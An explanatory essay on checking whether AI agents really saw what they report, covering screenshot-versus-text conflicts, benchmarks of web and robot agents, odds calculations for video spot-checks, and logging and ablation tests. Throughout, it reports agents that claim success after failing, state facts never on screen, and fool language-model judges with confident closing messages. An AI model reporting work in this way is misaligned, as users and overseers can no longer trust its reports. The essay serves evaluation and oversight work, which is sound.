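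The researchers also tested the models on 114 items that were listed in the code of mobile apps but did not appear on screen, as two people confirmed. Three of the four models reported that the item was visible in 75 to 99% of cases. The fourth did so in 19%, although it was among the worst on outdated values.

In a separate test with edited pages, the researchers erased the conflicting words from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input. The model then gave the answer on screen in 63% of the cases where it had followed the text, compared with 3% when they erased the same number of random words. The model could usually read the picture it received, but had answered from the text. Two people given both the screenshot and the text followed the wrong text only 3% of the time.

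Telling a model that the screenshot is authoritative can improve its descriptions. GPT-5.4 corrected 82% of its text-based answers when given this instruction, but a similar one hardly helped open models that had to choose what to click from a list of the page's elements.

An agent can also report something it did not observe. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked an agent what the health website WebMD says about burnout. It answered that WebMD recognizes burnout as a real medical condition. The page it had reached was a list of loosely related search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on screen.

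Nam and colleagues' benchmark has 220 web tasks and scores each one in three stages. The agent must complete the task, the necessary evidence must have appeared on its screen, and that evidence must support its main claims. They report that even strong commercial agents lose much of their apparent success at the later stages, especially when the evidence is visual or the user's requirements are only implied. A correct answer from memory fails this test. That is reasonable for prices and availability, because an agent can't know the current values without checking.

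### Robots that report success

Robot benchmarks test a similar kind of report, the agent's claim that it has finished a physical task. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents use camera images, contact sensors and the robot's state to judge whether they have finished, and a separate program checks the outcome. Each system made 75 attempts.

| System | Successful attempts | Reports of success | False reports of success | Failures it admitted |
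|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 55 | 57 | 3 (5%) | 70.0% |
| Opus Reference | 37 | 49 | 13 (27%) | 36.8% |
| Opus Claude Code | 34 | 41 | 11 (27%) | 29.3% |

The percentages of false reports are shares of all reports of success, so they give a reader the chance that such a report is false. Some failed attempts have no report because the agent reached its limit first. In another benchmark, *RoboARCade* (2026), 33 to 63% of the episodes that agents ended as complete were failures.

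An agent may give a false report because it misread an image, didn't look again after its last action, or reported success as a way to stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents that reported success without having made any progress, and notes that it's impossible to tell from their behavior alone whether they misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to stop.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 manipulation tasks. The agents could not see the scorer's verdict, and each episode continued after the robot had reached its goal, so they had to recognize for themselves when they had finished. They frequently declared success despite observable failures. Checking each action as it happened was not enough, because a robot can place every block correctly and still leave a tower that falls over.

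A second model that reads only the final report will not reliably catch such errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents whose claims could be checked against a database. Among the agent designs that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures ended in a claim of success. Language model judges tended to treat the confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

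### What a correct answer is worth

A user without access to an agent's records can still ask it questions about a video the user knows. Correct answers then change the odds that the agent had the video:

new odds = old odds × P(correct with the video) / P(correct without it)

In Piercy and colleagues' tests on LVBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 84.1% of the questions correctly with the video and 40.4% without it. One correct answer therefore multiplies the odds that the model had the video by 0.841 / 0.404, or about 2.1. The agent Gaia scored 82.3% with the video and 38.3% without it, which gives nearly the same factor.

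Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the agent had the video by about 2.1, so five independent correct answers multiply them by about 39. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability at about 97.5%, while a skeptic who began at 10% would reach only about 81%.

The table shows how much stronger the same evidence would be if blind accuracy were at chance.

| Result of the spot check | Blind accuracy 40.4% | Blind accuracy 25% |
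|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | × 2.1 | × 3.4 |
| Five correct answers | × 39 | × 430 |
| Four correct answers and one wrong | × 5.0 | × 27 |
| One wrong answer | × 0.27 | × 0.21 |

With the actual blind accuracy, a single wrong answer reduces the factor for five questions from 39 to 5, because a model with the video seldom gets a question wrong.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent given whether the agent had the video. Five questions about the same rope might provide little more evidence than one. Near-copies are common in the benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, so questions taken from one of them can easily break this assumption. The calculation also assumes that the agent had the video for all five questions or for none, but it could have received the video for only some.

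The average factor of 2.1 applies only if the spot-check questions also resemble LVBench's and the agent performs about as well as Gemini 3.6 Flash. It does not apply to a question whose answer is obvious without the video. If a model would say "a rope" with or without the video, that answer leaves the odds unchanged. Questions without answer options are usually harder to guess, so correct answers to them could raise the odds more, if the agent can answer them when it has the video.

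The factor of 2.1 compares an agent that has the video with one that has only the question, but a video agent that does not inspect frames may still have captions and a transcript. In one set of tests with transcripts, Deep Video Discovery scored 71.9% on LVBench with all its tools and 63.5% without its frame-inspection tool. The factor for that comparison is 0.719 / 0.635, or about 1.13, and five correct answers raise it only to 1.9. Ordinary questions can therefore show whether an agent had some information about a video, but they hardly show whether it inspected the frames or relied on captions.

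Even the larger factors concern whether a model had access to the video, not whether it used the video. The 84.1% is an average over all the questions Gemini answered with the video available, including any for which it ignored the frames.

### Checking that an agent received the frames

The best evidence that frames arrived is a log written by the software that delivered them. It should record which frames each model received, at what times and resolution, and whether any request failed. It should also distinguish a caption search from a frame inspection, and an answer the agent chose to give from one it gave because it ran out of steps. A user could then rule out a claim about a part of the video that no model opened.

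Long logs are hard to check, even for a model. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge agents' records. It agreed with people on 89 to 97% of the judgments when it first extracted the evidence from the screenshots, but on only 58 to 72% when it worked straight from the images. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes matching each requirement of a task to the most relevant screenshots, so that the verifier does not have to search through all of them at once.

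Timestamps let a reader check a model's description against the video. If the model reports a red rope at 0:42, the reader can open the video at that point and look for it. *HANSEL* (2026) applies the same idea to web agents by marking the steps a person needs to verify an answer, including the search terms and filters as well as the final page. To verify that an agent found the cheapest hotel, for example, a reader needs to see the page with its price and know which hotels the agent's filters excluded.

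A reader can use a timestamp to confirm that a claim is true, but not that the agent got the claim from that moment in the video. Showing that requires tests that remove the cited evidence. Timestamps also don't reveal important events that the report leaves out. To find those, someone has to watch at least a sample of the footage before reading the report.

### Checking that it used them

Questions with unexpected answers are more informative than ordinary ones. Suppose a user asks which tool a cook used to stir a pot, and the video shows a screwdriver. If an agent would answer "a screwdriver" 80% of the time with the video and 2% without it, that answer multiplies the odds that the agent had the video by 40, about as much as five ordinary LVBench questions. The user needs to know the answer in advance and make sure it doesn't appear in the title, transcript or captions. A wrong answer is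 harder to interpret, because an agent that received the frames may still have relied more on its expectations.

Testers can check whether an agent will describe a video it did not receive by occasionally giving it a blank video, the wrong video or no video. They should use all three, because a model that handles one correctly may still fail on another. With an agent like Deep Video Discovery, testers must swap the video before the software writes its captions. Otherwise the planner will still find captions of the original video and may answer correctly from those. An agent that passes has shown that it can detect the wrong input, but when given the right video it may still describe what it expects rather than what the video shows.

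The user can also rerun the request with the video, captions and transcript removed. Claims that appear in both reports are weak evidence of what the video shows, even if they are true. Claims that appear only with the video are more likely to depend on it, but reports also vary from run to run. Two or three runs in each condition would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation. This check requires more runs than the others, and matching reports don't prove that the agent ignored the video.

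An agent should get credit for saying "I did not see this". The statement should specify what the agent inspected, because "I found no rope in the frames from 0:40 to 0:50" is evidence about the video, while "I did not open that part" only describes the search. The scoring must also penalize unnecessary refusals. In Qiu and colleagues' test, the two inspectors refused 22% and 27% of the clips that came from the annotated evidence.

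### When a correct report may be enough

One can object that the source of a correct report does not matter. Someone who asks a video agent for a recipe wants the right ingredients, and may not care whether the agent found them in the frames, the transcript or its general knowledge. People also use what they already know to interpret what they see. If an agent that combines sources is right more often than one that uses only the frames, it is the better tool for most purposes.

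This is a good argument when a user needs a fact that does not depend on one recording, or when the developer has measured the agent's accuracy on the same kind of task. It is weaker when the recording matters because something unusual might have happened.

Suppose a care home uses an agent to detect falls, and one clip in 1,000 contains a fall. An agent that always reports "no fall" will be right 99.9% of the time but will never detect a fall. The home would need to test the agent separately on clips with falls and on clips of movements that resemble falls, such as someone kneeling to pick up a cup.

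People install alarms to learn when something unusual happens, so an agent that fills gaps in what it observed with what normally happens will be least reliable when they most need it. False alarms are also a problem, because staff who receive many may stop responding.

Testimony must also be independent of the other evidence. Suppose a caller tells the police that a man has a knife, and an agent with access to the call writes that the body-camera video shows a knife. If the agent based that statement on the call rather than the video, its report adds no evidence, even if the man did have a knife. A court that treated the call and the report as independent sources would count the same claim twice.
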